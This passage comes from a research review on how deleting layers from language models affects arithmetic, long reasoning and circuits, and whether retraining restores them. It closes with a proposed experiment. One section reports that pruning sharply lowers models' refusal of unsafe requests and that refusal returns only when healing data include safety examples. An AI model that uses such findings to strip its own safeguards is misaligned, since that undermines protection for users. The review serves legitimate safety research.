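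Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned Minitron, a public model that had undergone the longest retraining they examined. Its developers had removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then trained the rest to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. Even after the further fine-tuning, Minitron had not regained simple arithmetic. It scored 13% on the test, compared with 58% for the original model and about 10% for picking a digit at random.

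This is the best evidence that an ability can stay lost despite long training, but it comes from one model, and the researchers treat it as suggestive. Minitron's developers reported better results on other tasks after further stages of training that included maths and code. The original model's low score on such easy questions also suggests that the format was hard for reasons besides arithmetic.

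Long chains of reasoning are even more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied two models whose accuracy normally improves when they are allowed more reasoning tokens. Removing one layer from s1.1-7B disrupted this improvement. Qwen3-8B largely kept the improvement with one layer removed, but not with two or three removed. Its MMLU score declined only gradually as layers were removed.

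Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions helped but did not restore the original performance, and the gap widened as the models received more tokens for reasoning. The researchers do not rule out that retraining at a much larger scale could close it.

A model's outputs can look recovered when its ability has not returned. Deleting one layer from s1.1-7B raised the share of answers containing a long passage repeated at least ten times from 30% to 83%, and fine-tuning reduced it to zero. But on one problem, the pruned model correctly found the prime number 17 and then repeated the same sentence about it, while the fine-tuned model wrote an orderly argument that settled on 11 and gave the wrong answer.

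Wang, Lyu and colleagues also used another language model to count three behaviors in s1.1-7B's solutions to 30 competition problems. The ranges in the table cover six fine-tuned versions, each with one or two layers removed by one of three methods.

| Habit, average count per solution | Intact model | Pruned and fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| Going back to revise a step | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
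| Setting a subgoal | 5.0 | 3.0 to 4.1 |

The researchers say that fine-tuning failed to restore these habits in most cases, but their results look more mixed. Checking and revising returned to about their original frequency, and only subgoals remained clearly rarer. The models probably learned to imitate the checking and revising in the worked solutions, so a test for whether a behaviour has returned has to measure whether it still works.

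### Whether refusal comes back

Deleting layers can also weaken safety behaviour. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that intact models from several families refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests, while the pruned versions refused 29% to 51%.

The effect of healing on refusal depended on the model and the training data. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Healing on a mixture that included safety examples restored both tendencies, even with only a million tokens. A model healed with a second recipe, which used no safety examples, refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. Since 50% is within the range for pruned models before healing, this recipe may have restored little or none of the lost refusal.

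This comes close to comparing training with and without examples of a behaviour. It suggests that refusal returns when the training data include examples of it and may not return otherwise. But the recipes could also have differed in how much of the other data they used. Because refusal is a general tendency, its quick return doesn't show whether the old mechanism survived.

### What these studies leave out

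All of these studies measure what a model can do before and after it loses layers. Even the work on arithmetic and brackets, which tracks specific abilities, doesn't identify the components responsible for them after healing. A restored score could come from backups that already existed, components that changed roles, or new mechanisms.

Scores can also hide serious damage to a circuit. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed heads or MLP neurons from GPT-2 and traced the effect on the indirect-object circuit. In one version, they removed 30% of the neurons but kept all 26 of the circuit's heads. This version chose the correct name only 17.7% of the time, because the name movers attended mostly to the wrong name. Yet it predicted simple stories better than a version that had lost 30% of its heads at random, even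 though that other version chose the correct name 36.4% of the time.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation for the reversal is doubtful, because they say that the method removed the largest neurons but describe a procedure that removes those with the smallest weights. Their measurements still show that a circuit can be structurally intact and produce the wrong answer. They did not delete layers or retrain the models, so they could not see whether the circuit recovered.

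Research on distillation comes closer. DistilGPT-2 has six layers, which its developers copied from every other layer of GPT-2 and then trained, partly to imitate the original. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares the inner workings of the two models, including their circuits for the indirect-object task. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) also studies how distillation reorganises a model internally. These comparisons can show where a function ends up in a smaller model. But DistilGPT-2 is a single model, and its developers did not choose which layers to remove based on their role in a particular behaviour. Comparing it with GPT-2 therefore can't show which effects are specific to removing those layers.

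None of these studies deletes the layers known to carry a behaviour, continues training and then identifies which components carry it afterwards. Such a study may exist in the extensive research on model compression, but it isn't among the best-known work on layer pruning.

### An experiment that follows one behaviour

The experiment would begin with a behaviour whose circuit is known in the intact model. The indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small is the obvious candidate. Deleting layers 9 and 10 would remove all three name mover heads and some of their backups. But the model has only twelve layers, so losing two could cause severe general damage. A Pythia model with 24 or 32 layers would be a better choice if the circuit is concentrated in a few of them. Its training text is also public, so researchers could continue training on the same kind of data.

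They would need six training runs, all of the same length:

| Layers deleted | Training data with examples of the behaviour | Training data without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Those that carry the behaviour | Can the behaviour return? | Does it return without being taught? |
| The same number of other layers | Does general damage limit the behaviour? | Does general damage weaken it? |
| None | Does extra training strengthen it? | Does it fade without practice? |

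The researchers should choose other layers whose deletion raises the general loss by a similar amount. Otherwise, the behaviour might return more slowly in one model only because that model was more badly damaged. To find out whether the training taught the behaviour from scratch, they would also need a model that never had it, as in the relearning tests.

The runs without examples are the hardest to set up. Ordinary prose contains many sentences in which one of two names appears twice, and a filter would miss some of them. In these runs, the shortened model also shouldn't be trained to imitate the intact one, because the intact model's predictions could pass on the behaviour.

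An alternative is to first train the model to produce an artificial behaviour, such as a fixed reply to an invented phrase, because this is easy to keep out of the later training data. But models may store such a behaviour more superficially than one learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect this is true of facts. Testing one behaviour of each kind would be best.

The researchers should measure the behaviour after the deletion but before any further training, to see how much the remaining layers compensate with fixed weights. They should then trace the circuit at several points during training. They could also rank the intact model's heads with the conditional co-ablation method of Gong and colleagues. If the heads that later take over already ranked near the top, training probably strengthened existing backups. If they ranked near the bottom, training more likely built a new route.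 The runs with nothing deleted would show how often heads change roles without a deletion.

The replacement computation could form in layers before or after the deleted one. A later layer could take over because the residual stream still carries the information that the deleted layer read, as long as the later layer comes before the components that need the result. In the experiments by Fel and colleagues, by contrast, the ablation blocked the feature itself, so later layers could not recover it.

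### Why the behaviour might return

If the training data reward the behaviour and the information it needs is still available, the remaining layers should start to rebuild the behaviour. This seems to happen when researchers prune neurons, as in the experiment by Lo and colleagues, and the return of refusal in Qwen is consistent with this.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) makes safety training more robust by identifying the neurons most important for safety, then gradually pruning them all during fine-tuning, starting with the most important. The finished models resist attacks better than models that keep these neurons, so other neurons must be able to support safe behaviour. Pruning random neurons instead barely helped, lowering the attack success rate from 0.52 without pruning to 0.50. Removing the safety neurons all at once helped noticeably less than removing them gradually. Deleting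 a layer is just as sudden and also removes everything else in the layer, so recovery may be harder.

### Why the loss might last

Minitron is the strongest evidence on this side, because it had still not regained simple arithmetic after far more training than an ordinary healing run. If arithmetic needs several steps in sequence, it may be impossible to fit the same method into half the layers, however long the model trains. The model would need a method with fewer steps, and gradual changes to the old weights might not lead to one.

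Lack of depth is only one possible explanation. Arithmetic may have been too rare in the training text to have much effect on the loss, in which case more examples would help even though the model is shallower. Healing with QLoRA could also limit recovery, since it trains only small additions to weights that stay fixed. Shrestha and colleagues found that QLoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning, but their runs used far less data than Minitron's.

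The proposed experiment could test the role of depth by inserting untrained layers in place of the removed ones. If the new layers' output matrices start at zero, the layers have no effect until training changes those matrices, so the model starts with exactly the same predictions as the shortened one. If the behaviour returned only in the model with the new layers, a lack of capacity had been preventing its recovery. To separate the effect of depth from that of the number of weights, the researchers could widen the remaining MLPs of another shortened model to add the same number of weights.
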